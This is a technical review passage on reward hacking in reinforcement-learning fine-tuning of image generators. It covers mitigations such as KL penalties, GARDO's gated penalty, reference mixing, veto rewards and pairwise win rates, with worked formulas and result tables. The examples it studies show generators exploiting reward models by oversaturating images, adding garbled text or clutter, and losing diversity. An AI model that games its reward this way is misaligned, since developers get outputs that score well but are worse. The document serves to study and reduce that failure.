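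Developers can start checking for over-optimisation before training. *CriticHack* uses the formula for the optimal policy to predict which outcomes optimisation will amplify. Suppose 2% of the reference model's outputs have a certain fault, and the reward model scores them 0.3 higher than the rest, which all score the same. At β = 0.1, the odds of the fault grow by a factor of e³, about 20, and the optimal policy produces it 29% of the time. This method can't predict faults that are absent from the outputs sampled from the reference model, and real training may not reach the optimum.

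### A stopping rule fixed in advance

Twenty checkpoints and five evaluators give a developer 100 scores to choose from, and some of them will probably support whichever checkpoint the developer already likes. A rule written before the run removes much of that freedom. For an image generator, it might read as follows:

1. Train for at most 2,000 steps and save a checkpoint every 100.
2. Exclude any checkpoint in which a listed fault is more than one percentage point more common than in the reference model, or in which diversity has fallen below a set level.
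3. Of those that remain, take the earliest whose main held-out score is within one standard error of the best.
4. Release it only if people prefer it to the reference model in a new blind comparison, with the whole 95% margin above one half.

The second step is for cases like those in *CriticHack*, where a growing failure doesn't show up in average success. The third step relies on Gao and colleagues' curves being flat near the top, so stopping early loses little performance.

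The rule can still fail. It covers only the faults on the list, and measuring a fault rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 outputs per checkpoint. A cap on training steps may also end a run whose quality would have recovered after a dip. And a developer who repeats the run until a checkpoint passes regains the freedom the rule was meant to remove. A model that is no better than the reference has about a 2.5% chance of passing the final comparison by luck, but over 20 separate attempts the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers should therefore also report how many runs failed the rule.

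## Limiting how far training moves the model

The simplest way to limit reward hacking is to stop training early. With DDPO and AlignProp, another early method for image generators, the developers inspected samples during training and stopped when the images began to deteriorate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that this is hard to scale because a person must watch the images. Stopping early also prevents further improvements that are unrelated to the exploit.

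A KL penalty applies throughout training, but in Gao and colleagues' text experiments it helped little more than stopping training early, so it may not be worth using. *PRDP* (2024) provided early evidence that the penalty helps image generators, using an aesthetic score as the reward and 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, ended up generating similar images for every prompt, while PRDP, which has one, kept its images matched to their prompts. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

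### What the penalty measures and what it costs

If the policy and the reference model both use a random sampler that adds noise with standard deviation s, the KL divergence for one denoising step is

$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2s^2}$$

where μ_θ and μ_ref are their predicted positions. If training shifts one value in the image by 0.1 at a step where s is 0.2, the charge is 0.125 nats. Adding up the charges for all values and steps, and averaging over the policy's own samples, gives the KL divergence for the whole denoising path. The predicted positions depend on the predicted velocities, so in practice the penalty is a squared difference between the two models' velocities.

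This penalty limits changes to the images only indirectly, because different paths can end in similar images. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the penalty is even less closely tied to changes in the images in methods that train on the forward process, which usually weight the steps by a rule of thumb.

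*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the downside of the penalty by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT on GenEval's object-counting and position rules. The reward did not include PickScore, HPSv3 or diversity. The last row shows the paper's own method, also called GARDO.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
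| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

The penalty slowed training. With it, GenEval reached only 0.72 after 400 steps, and after 1,200 steps it was still below the 0.94 of the run without a penalty. But the penalty also kept the HPSv3 score higher. At a GenEval score of 0.90, the penalised model scored 10.04 on HPSv3, compared with 5.66 for the unpenalised model at 0.94. The difference in GenEval is probably too small to explain that gap.

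The penalty also didn't stop over-optimisation. Between steps 400 and 1,200, GenEval rose while PickScore, HPSv3 and diversity fell, and PickScore ended below its starting value. The unpenalised run gives clearer evidence of reward hacking in DiffusionNFT than its developers' own tests did.

### Penalising only suspicious images

He and colleagues argue that most images don't need a penalty, because the reward ranks them correctly. GARDO therefore penalises only images that the trained reward rates much more highly than other reward models do. It measures this with

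$$U(x_i)=w(\tilde R,x_i)-\frac1K\sum_{n=1}^{K}w(\hat R_n,x_i),\qquad w(R,x_i)=\frac1B\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1\big[R(x_i)>R(x_j)\big]$$

Here R̃ is the trained reward, R̂₁ to R̂_K are the auxiliary reward models, and B is the number of images in the batch. The function w is the share of the batch that an image outscores under a given reward, so rewards with different scales can be compared. GARDO uses two auxiliary models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

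Suppose a batch has ten images and the reward measures how accurately each image renders the requested text. One image shows the correct words on a blurred grey background. It beats nine images on text accuracy, two on aesthetics and four on ImageReward, so U = 0.9 − (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. A well-made shop sign beats eight, seven and nine images on the same measures, so U = 0.8 − (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0. If GARDO penalises the 10% of images with the highest U, only the first image receives the KL penalty, and training on the shop sign can move the model towards a higher reward without that penalty.

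Although He and colleagues call U "uncertainty", it measures disagreement in only one direction. An image that the auxiliary models score highly and the trained reward scores low gets a negative value and no penalty. The penalised share starts at 10%. It grows by a tenth when the batch's average U exceeds every value from the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when the average is below all of them. In their runs, the share stayed around 10%.

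GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy after 100 gradient steps, or sooner if the KL divergence passes a threshold. Without these updates, the penalty would keep growing as the policy improved.

The third part of GARDO favours variety. It multiplies an image's advantage by the distance d_i to the most similar image in its group, but only if the advantage is positive:

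$$A_i'=\begin{cases}d_i\,A_i & \text{if } A_i>0\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If two images both have an advantage of 1 and distances of 0.4 and 0.1, the more distinctive one gets four times as much weight. A strange image with a below-average score gains nothing, which closes part of the loophole in DiverseGRPO's cluster bonus, but a strange image whose reward is too high can still benefit.

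The next table shows results for GRPO after 2,000 steps on GenEval. The last four rows are for runs that omit GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation or use a version of GARDO.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
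| KL penalty on every image, no division | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage to the other scores, though PickScore and HPSv3 both ended slightly below the original model's. On the text-writing reward, GARDO's HPSv3 score was 9.75 after 600 steps, just above the original model's, and fell to 9.51 after 1,400.

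Applying a penalty to every image can limit what a model learns. In one test, generators trained to draw one to nine objects had to draw ten, which the original model managed 1% of the time. After training, the success rate was 38% with GARDO, 28% with no penalty, and 9% with a KL penalty on every image (β = 0.04).

Some of GARDO's other reported gains are weaker evidence. The GARDO paper counts the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures, although GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise. It also measures diversity with the same image features that GARDO's diversity weighting uses. PickScore and HPSv3 are more independent, so the tables here use them.

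The gate works only if the auxiliary models don't share the trained reward's errors. An aesthetic predictor can easily detect a blurred background that a text reader doesn't measure. It may be much less useful against the glossy look that HPSv2 overrates, because it may overrate that look too. He and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and report that GARDO improved scores not used in training more than a KL penalty on every image did. That is their only test on a learned preference reward, and they scored the results with reward models. They have not tested GARDO on video, where running several reward models would take more compute.

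### Anchoring to data

DDRL, a method from 2025, compares the policy with a fixed set of data instead of with the reference model's predictions on the policy's own samples. According to the survey of GRPO methods by Liu and colleagues, its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the forward KL divergence, as in the example of the robot that can grasp a cup from either side. In practice, DDRL continues ordinary denoising training on real images or samples from the pre-trained model, alongside reinforcement learning.

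The forward penalty is better at preserving variety than at preventing new faults. Suppose an artefact appears in one image in 10,000 before training and in 5% afterwards, while the relative proportions of all other images stay the same. The usual reverse penalty for this change is 0.26 nats, but the forward penalty is only 0.05 because the policy still covers nearly all of the data.

According to the survey, more than a million GPU-hours of experiments and 10,000 human evaluations support DDRL, but those figures don't show how much it helps. Su and colleagues' video experiments give a reason for caution, because their generator's videos lost most of their motion despite continued training on real clips.

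### Penalising change in the finished images

Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity penalty but add a reward that depends on the finished images as a group. In the main version, an image x receives

$$\mathbb E_{x'\sim\pi}\,\|x-x'\|^b-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\|x-y\|^b$$

where b is a number between 0 and 2. The first term is the average distance to the policy's other images for the same prompt, and the second is the average distance to the reference model's images. Take an image whose average distances are 3 and 5. It resembles the policy's other images more than the reference model's, so it receives −2. An image with distances of 5 and 4 receives +1. Training adds a multiple of this number to the image's advantage. The calculation uses the generator's compressed image format and eight reference images per prompt, so it needs no extra network.

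A second version uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of image features. A third uses DreamSim and only pushes the policy's images apart. All three make each training step 3% to 9% longer.

Passaro and colleagues also offer a useful way to compare methods. They compare the first checkpoint at which each run reaches a given reward, and repeat every run three times. If runs were compared after a fixed number of steps, a penalty that merely slows training would look safe, because the policy would have had less chance to exploit the reward. *iADD* (2026) similarly compares diversity at equal reward and reward at equal diversity. It found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but gave a worse balance of reward and diversity than its own method did without the penalty.

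Passaro and colleagues built on RAM, a forward-process method with an ordinary KL penalty. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at a score of 0.96 on each of two rewards, GenEval's object rules and text-reading accuracy. FID measures distance from the original model's images, so a lower FID means less drift.

| Training | FID, GenEval | Diversity, GenEval | FID, text | Diversity, text |
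|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM, best KL setting | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With distance to other images | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

Each version reduced drift, increased diversity or did both, but even the most diverse one was a quarter less diverse than the original model on GenEval. Their PickScore and ImageReward scores stayed close to RAM's. Lower drift isn't always better, because real improvements also move images away from the original model's, and staying close to that model preserves its biases. Passaro and colleagues tested only image generators.

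Their experiments also give evidence that a KL penalty does more than early stopping. When RAM had to reach a reward of 0.96 on text, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered FID from 219 to 137 and raised diversity from 0.128 to 0.192. Stopping the β = 2 run earlier could not have achieved this, because the run would not yet have reached the required reward. However, the benefit has a limit, as not all GenEval runs with β = 4 reached 0.95.

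### Adapting the penalty and moving the reference

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, start from the same rearranged formula as DPO. DPO cancels the formula's unknown constant by comparing two outputs for the same prompt. Centered reward distillation, or CRD, cancels it by subtracting a weighted group average. Its loss is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[(r_i-\bar r)-(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})\Big]^2$$

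where r_i is the image's reward and R̂_i is β times the estimated log-ratio between the policy and a reference. The estimate compares how accurately the two models predict the velocity for that image. Once the gaps in R̂ match the gaps in reward, the loss is zero and stops pushing the policy.

CRD adds a KL penalty for moving away from the original model and multiplies it by the image's reward, which is scaled from 0 to 1. An image with a text accuracy of 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty and one at 0.9 gets nine-tenths, so the model can change more quickly where its results are poor. Unlike GARDO, which penalises high scores that look suspicious, CRD penalises all high scores, including deserved ones. CRD needs no auxiliary reward models.

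The penalty compares the policy with the original model running with classifier-free guidance. Forward-process methods often train without guidance, but the original model is much weaker without it, so a strong penalty towards the unguided model would make the policy produce poor images again.

After training on GenEval, CRD and DiffusionNFT had similar GenEval scores (0.93 and 0.92), but CRD scored 0.284 on HPSv2.1 and DiffusionNFT 0.253, compared with 0.279 for the original model. Training on the text-reading reward produced a larger HPSv2.1 gap, with CRD at 0.281 and DiffusionNFT at 0.196. Some of that gap may be because CRD optimised the reward less, reaching a text-reading accuracy of 0.92 compared with DiffusionNFT's 0.97.

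CRD uses two references because one that moves can't prevent gradual drift. Suppose training reaches the optimal policy for a given β, the developer makes that policy the new reference, and training starts again. After n rounds the policy is

$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_{0}(y)\,e^{\,n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a penalty n times weaker. With a reward gap of 0.5, ten rounds at β = 1 give the same 148-to-1 odds as one round at β = 0.1, although no round moves the policy far from its current reference.

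Zhu and colleagues saw this kind of drift when they let CRD's moving reference follow the policy too quickly. Training on text accuracy sped up, but the KL divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed into plain lettering on flat backgrounds. GARDO has no fixed anchor, and its resets may explain why its HPSv3 score on the text-writing task slipped between 600 and 1,400 steps. A developer who moves the reference should also measure drift from the original model.

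### Weakening a model after training

A developer can also reduce drift after training has finished. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, mix the trained model with the reference model while generating an image. For optimal policies, the mixture has a simple meaning:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*(y)^{\lambda}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,\lambda r(y)/\beta}$$

Mixing the reference and trained models, with weight λ on the trained one, gives the policy that training would have produced with a penalty of β/λ instead of β. DeRaDiff approximates this policy by mixing the two models' predictions at every denoising step. If both models add the same amount of noise, the mixed prediction is (1 − λ)μ_ref + λμ_trained. For example, with λ = 0.25, predictions of 0.4 from the reference model and 0.8 from the trained one give 0.5.

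Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL, an image generator, on human preferences at six values of β from 500 to 10,000. These values are on a different scale from the β = 0.1 in earlier examples. The model trained at β = 500 showed reward hacking. Mixing it with the original model at λ = 0.25 produced images similar in style and detail to those from a model trained at β = 2,000.

For λ between 0 and 1, the mixtures' average PickScore differed from that of separately trained models by only 0.00036, or 0.15%. But the scores of the models trained at β = 1,000 to 10,000 differed by at most 0.0006. DeRaDiff can therefore help a developer avoid a setting that causes severe reward hacking, but PickScore can't reliably show which of the remaining settings is best. Values of λ above 1 exaggerate the effects of training and eventually produce artefacts like those of reward hacking.

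Mixing weakens an exploit but doesn't remove it. If a fault appears in 1% of the reference model's images and 50% of the trained model's, an exact mixture at λ = 0.5 has it in about 9% of its images. Real improvements shrink in the same way. Each image also needs predictions from both models, but this takes far less compute than another training run, at about 336 GPU-hours.

### Which rewards the tests used

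Most of the newer methods have their main results on rewards that follow fixed rules.

| Tests | Reward during training | Learned from people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GARDO, main tests | Object rules; text reading | No |
| GARDO on FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2 | Yes |
| Passaro and colleagues | Object rules; text reading | No |
| CRD | Object rules; text reading | No |
| DeRaDiff | Human preferences | Yes |
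| *PRDP*, KL test | Aesthetic score | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Aesthetic score; PickScore; HPSv2 | Yes |

When a generator exploits such rules, preference models can often detect the damage, but they may miss it if the reward is also a preference model. So a method's success with rule-based rewards is only indirect evidence that it will work with learned preferences.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used learned rewards and trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate rewards for unfinished images. They attributed over-optimisation partly to *primacy bias*, the tendency of a network to overfit its earliest experience, and partly to rewards that ignored the intermediate denoising steps. Periodically resetting the critic's active neurons reduced over-optimisation more than a KL penalty did, but resetting its dormant neurons made the problem worse. Unlike the older kind of algorithm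 they used, GRPO has no critic to reset, so this remedy doesn't transfer directly to most current training.

### What a small KL divergence can hide

A low KL divergence guarantees little if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

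Suppose the reference model produces an image scoring above t with probability 1/t². A policy that produces images scoring above 1,000 once in 100 attempts, instead of once in a million, would raise the average reward by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference model. A policy that produces images scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts would raise the average by at least as much, with a divergence of 0.0013 nats. Users would see almost no improvement from this second policy, because the other 9,999 images would be the same as before. If rewards followed a bell curve, a divergence of 0.0013 nats could raise the average by at most 0.05 standard deviations.

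By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true reward without limit, provided true reward has no upper bound. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality. For example, an error that grows with glossiness depends on features that also affect quality.

In tests of two language reward models, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text that would fool one of them found no way to raise the average reward much with a small change to the model. Producing the best text found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model and added less than 0.03 to the average reward. These results are reassuring for those two models, but they aren't direct evidence about rewards for images, video or sound.

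A reward with an upper limit, such as text accuracy between 0 and 1, can't have heavy tails. He and colleagues' unpenalised runs show that generators can still hack such rewards, though not by finding a few images with enormous scores. GRPO gives some protection even when the reward has no limit, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 24, this keeps every image's advantage below about 4.8, however high its score. He and colleagues recommend removing that division. This is reasonable for a score that can't exceed 1, but it would also remove the cap on advantages for an unbounded learned reward.

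## Designing a reward that is harder to exploit

Penalties and early stopping limit how far a policy can exploit a reward's errors, but do not correct them. Developers can also work on the reward itself, by adding checks for what it misses or by changing how training uses its scores. The most detailed test of this on current image generators comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people compare images from two unnamed models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.2 [dev], a generator with 32 billion parameters, and Ideogram 4, which has 9.3 billion.

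Ban and colleagues trained their preference reward using about 5 million leaderboard votes on images from more than 100 generators. It is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, with a scalar head trained on the Bradley–Terry loss. To make it less sensitive to superficial differences, they slightly varied the colours of the training images and added faint noise.

Even with this much data, the preference reward was not enough by itself. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, the trained FLUX.2 beat the base model in 50.7% of comparisons, where 50% means no difference. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it won only 41.7%. The images stayed at least as attractive as the base model's but left out more and more of what the prompts described. Ideogram 4, the stronger base model, did much worse, with win rates of 26.6% and 28.5%.

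### Checklists and an intent gate

Ban and colleagues therefore added a *faithfulness* reward. Before training, a language model splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average. Some questions depend on others, so if the prompt asks for tiny skulls and the image has none, the question about their size also counts as a "no". Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions during training, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

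This reward reduced omissions but encouraged clutter, because extra objects can make the requested ones easier to recognise. One prompt described children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

A second checklist, the *constraint* reward, checks that the image contains nothing the prompt ruled out or did not request. Applying it to every prompt also removed harmless background detail. Someone who asks for an Impressionist country road probably won't mind a few flowers. To avoid this, an *intent gate* uses a language model to label each prompt strict, neutral or open, and applies the constraint reward only to strict prompts, about 3,100 of the 10,000 used in training. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model's strict-or-not decision on 89.5% of them. The gate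 raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% when Gemini was the judge, but hardly changed it when GPT-5.4 was.

The three rewards have different scales, so Ban and colleagues subtract each reward's average over the current batch, divide by its standard deviation, and add the results with equal weights.

### A veto for known failures

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the generator trained on these three rewards and found two recurring kinds of reward hacking. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism even when a prompt named another style, such as a storybook illustration.

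They wrote a detector for each fault. The first uses Qwen3.6-27B to check whether an image contains garbled or meaninglessly repeated text. Photorealism is harder to judge from one image, so the second detector compares the image with one from the frozen base model to judge which looks more like a photograph. It makes the comparison twice, once in each order, and applies only when the prompt calls for a style other than photography.

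A detected fault does not subtract a fixed penalty. It cancels the preference reward if that reward is positive:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}}=z_{\text{pref}}-v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},0)$$

Here z_pref is the standardised preference reward, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image scores +1.2 on preference, +0.3 on faithfulness and −0.1 on the constraint, for a total of 1.4. If the prompt asked for a watercolour and the image looks like a photograph, the veto removes the 1.2 and leaves 0.2. If the preference reward is negative, the veto changes nothing.

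The veto gives an image no points for avoiding a fault. If the detectors' outputs were added to the reward, a dull image with no lettering would gain points for having no garbled text, and the generator could learn to collect those points instead of drawing better pictures. Even with the veto, the generator still has some incentive to evade the detectors. In the example, a photographic image that the detector missed would keep its score of 1.2, which is higher than the score of an otherwise identical image that the detector caught.

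The next table shows how often each judge preferred the trained FLUX.2 to the base model. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness and gated constraint | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same three, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |
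| The same three, with detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Final model (average of the runs with and without the veto) | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The veto outperformed the added reward by 11 points under Gemini and 9 under GPT-5.4. The gap was wider when PickScore replaced Arena's preference reward. Adding a check to the reward does not always do harm, since Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward improved realism when they added it to other rewards.

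The case for having a veto at all is weaker. The run with the veto did slightly worse than the run without it when Gemini was the judge, and slightly better when GPT-5.4 was. Ban and colleagues report that clean lettering accounted for 9% of the veto run's wins and 3% of the other run's, which suggests that the garbled-text detector had some effect. They don't report how often either fault appeared before and after the veto, which would be the most direct test.

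### What the final model owes to the veto

The final model averages the changes that the two runs made to the base model's parameters. The runs mostly failed on different prompts. The one without the veto clearly lost to the base model on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the one with it on 234, but both lost on only 92.

Ban and colleagues credit the final model's performance to the combination of two reward designs. As a control, they averaged two checkpoints from the veto run. This average scored 64.4% under Gemini, compared with 66.0% for the final model. But two checkpoints from one run resemble each other more than two separate runs do, so averaging two runs with the same rewards and different random seeds might have worked equally well. Averaging may also pull the model back towards the base model wherever the two runs moved in different directions, much as DeRaDiff weakens a model after training.

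Every result comes from a single random seed. The margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, so differences of a few points could disappear if the training were repeated. Ban and colleagues also chose the best of five checkpoints for each run using the same 1,000 prompts. On 791 other prompts, the final model's win rate was 60.1%, and the runs with and without the veto tied at 56.3%.

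The constraint reward's contribution is also uncertain. It added 7.1 points under Gemini according to the paper's text, but 5.3 according to its table. With PickScore as the preference reward, the gain in the table is only 0.4 points under Gemini but 7.4 under GPT-5.4.

### More votes and live ratings

To find out how much the 5 million votes helped, Ban and colleagues repeated the three-reward training with earlier checkpoints of the preference model. They measured these win rates under Gemini:

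| Votes seen by the preference model | Win rate over base FLUX.2 |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase added 7 points, and the next 56-fold increase added only 3.5. This fits the diminishing returns in Aouad and colleagues' work on text models. However, more data also meant more training. The preference model learned from about 1,000 votes per update, so after 10,000 votes it had received only about ten updates. A model trained for longer on the same 10,000 votes might have done better.

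Whether Arena's votes work better than public data also depends on the judge. Under Gemini, the final model scored 66.0% with Arena's reward and 62.6% with PickScore as the preference reward. Under GPT-5.4, it scored 57.2% with Arena's reward and 62.3% with PickScore.

Arena then entered the models in its leaderboard, where users compared them with other generators without knowing which was which. The base FLUX.2 scored 1,133, the version trained without the veto 1,190, and the final model 1,202. The 69-point gain means that people should prefer the final model to the base about 60% of the time. The 12-point difference between the two trained versions is within the margin of error, which is about 13 points for the final model alone.

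Ideogram 4's rating rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which means the trained version should be preferred to the original in about 53% of comparisons. That put it above every other open model in the leaderboard's snapshot of 4 September 2026. Its training included an extra reward for correct lettering, because earlier training had made the model worse at writing text. Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking in the trained version, so they did not use the veto.

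These ratings are the strongest evidence in the study because people, rather than models, made the choices and the comparison included the base models. But Arena trained the generators, supplied the reward data and ran the test. The preference reward was trained on votes from the same leaderboard, so any bias common among its users could raise both the reward and the rating. An independent panel that checked separately for garbled text and unwanted photorealism would reveal more about reward hacking than another overall rating.

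The detectors also cover only faults someone has already noticed. A new exploit would not be penalized until a person found it, wrote a question about it and retrained the model. Rewards updated during training, like those in CORE, can adapt to a new exploit without anyone identifying it first, although they have their own instabilities.

### When tiny score differences drive training

A reward can also mislead training when it ranks images almost at random. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so four images with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 get the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as four with scores of 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the reward model's random error is around 0.002, the ranking in the first group is mostly noise, but it influences the generator as strongly as the clear differences in the second.

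In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. Random noise would tend to average out over many groups, but a small consistent bias would not. If a reward model always scores slightly darker images 0.001 higher, the division can turn that preference into a strong push towards darkness whenever the images' scores are otherwise close. Wang and colleagues saw images drift towards darkness when they trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward. With HPSv2, the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160, while the score kept rising.

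Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A reward model compares every pair of images in a group, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues used a version of UnifiedReward that writes out its reasoning before choosing the better image. The table compares the results on UniGenBench, their own test of how well images follow prompts, and on two other measures.

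| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO, direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 |

The fourth row is the important control because it keeps the same reward model but changes how training uses the scores. This change accounts for only 0.7 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.8-point gain over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench. Most of the gain came with the model that compares images directly. Wang and colleagues report that using win rates from the old scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but they show this with sample images, not a count or human ratings.

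Pref-GRPO only partly explains why win rates work better than raw scores. It argues that win rates vary more and therefore need less magnification, but the method still divides by the group's standard deviation. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, even if the images are almost identical. Win rates do limit the effect of one extreme score. With scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.400, ordinary GRPO gives the last image an advantage of 1.73, while win rates give it 1.34.

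Ban and colleagues avoid the magnification with less computation. They subtract the group's average score from each image's score, but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the images scoring 0.300 to 0.303 get advantages between −0.015 and 0.015, so the near-tie has almost no effect on training.

Comparing every pair also takes time, because a group of G images has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for 8 images, 120 for 16 and 276 for the 24 often used in GRPO. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the time spent on rewards per training step rose from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of 8 and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16. The second increase is more than fourfold, although the paper describes it as 3.1-fold. Developers who have only a scoring model can calculate win rates from its scores with almost no extra computation, but the control suggests that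 the improvement would be modest.

### Larger reward models

If rewards fail because they miss too much, a larger reward model might fail less. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this at ByteDance in *RewardDance*, using reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each model compares a new image with one of the best from a batch made for the same prompt before training. The new image's score is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is the better of the two. Wu and colleagues trained generators with ReFL, which uses the reward's gradients, and people then checked whether the images showed what the prompts described.

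| Reward model | Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons | Seedream 3.0, alignment score | FLUX.1-dev, alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 |

This is good evidence that larger reward models taught the generators to follow prompts better, particularly Seedream 3.0, ByteDance's own generator. Wu and colleagues also claim to have resolved reward hacking. They cite as evidence that the reward still varied widely late in training with the largest reward model but settled into a narrow range with the smaller ones. They interpret a narrow range as a sign that the generator has collapsed onto a few high-scoring types of image.

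Scores can vary widely and still be wrong. A generator could exploit the reward on some prompts and fail on others, which would keep the variance high. The scores are also probabilities, so their variance has to shrink as more of them approach 1, whether the images are excellent or overrated. A more demanding reward model would keep the variance high for longer, but a generator could still exploit it.

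The training curves in *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) suggest the opposite. The run on HPSv3 had a much wider spread of rewards than the run on a set of written rules, but only the HPSv3 run's images visibly deteriorated as the reward rose. GARDO at least checks for evidence that the scores are wrong, by comparing the trained reward with other reward models. To support their claim, Wu and colleagues would need to show people images from late checkpoints and ask them about faults as well as prompt alignment.

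### Learned rules

Kao and colleagues' method learns written rules, or *rubrics*, from only 256 comparisons, instead of training a large reward model. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one image in each pair and turns the explanations into general rules. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then gives the probability that each image satisfies each rule, and the reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

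Logistic regression chooses the weights by minimising

$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j|-\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(z_i\sum_j w_j\,\Delta s_{ij}\Big)$$

where Δs_ij is the difference between the two images' scores on rule j in comparison i, and z_i is 1 if people preferred the first image and −1 if they preferred the second. (The paper omits the minus sign before the second sum, which must be a misprint.) The first term charges for every weight, so rules that add little end up with a weight of zero. The method keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights. It then looks at 16 pairs that these rules rank wrongly, asks Gemini what they miss, and repeats the process for ten rounds.

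A developer can see which rules produced an image's score, as with VisionReward's checklist. In one of Kao and colleagues' examples, the prompt described only a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3 added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. Under the rules, the image scored high on visual quality but low on prompt details and structure.

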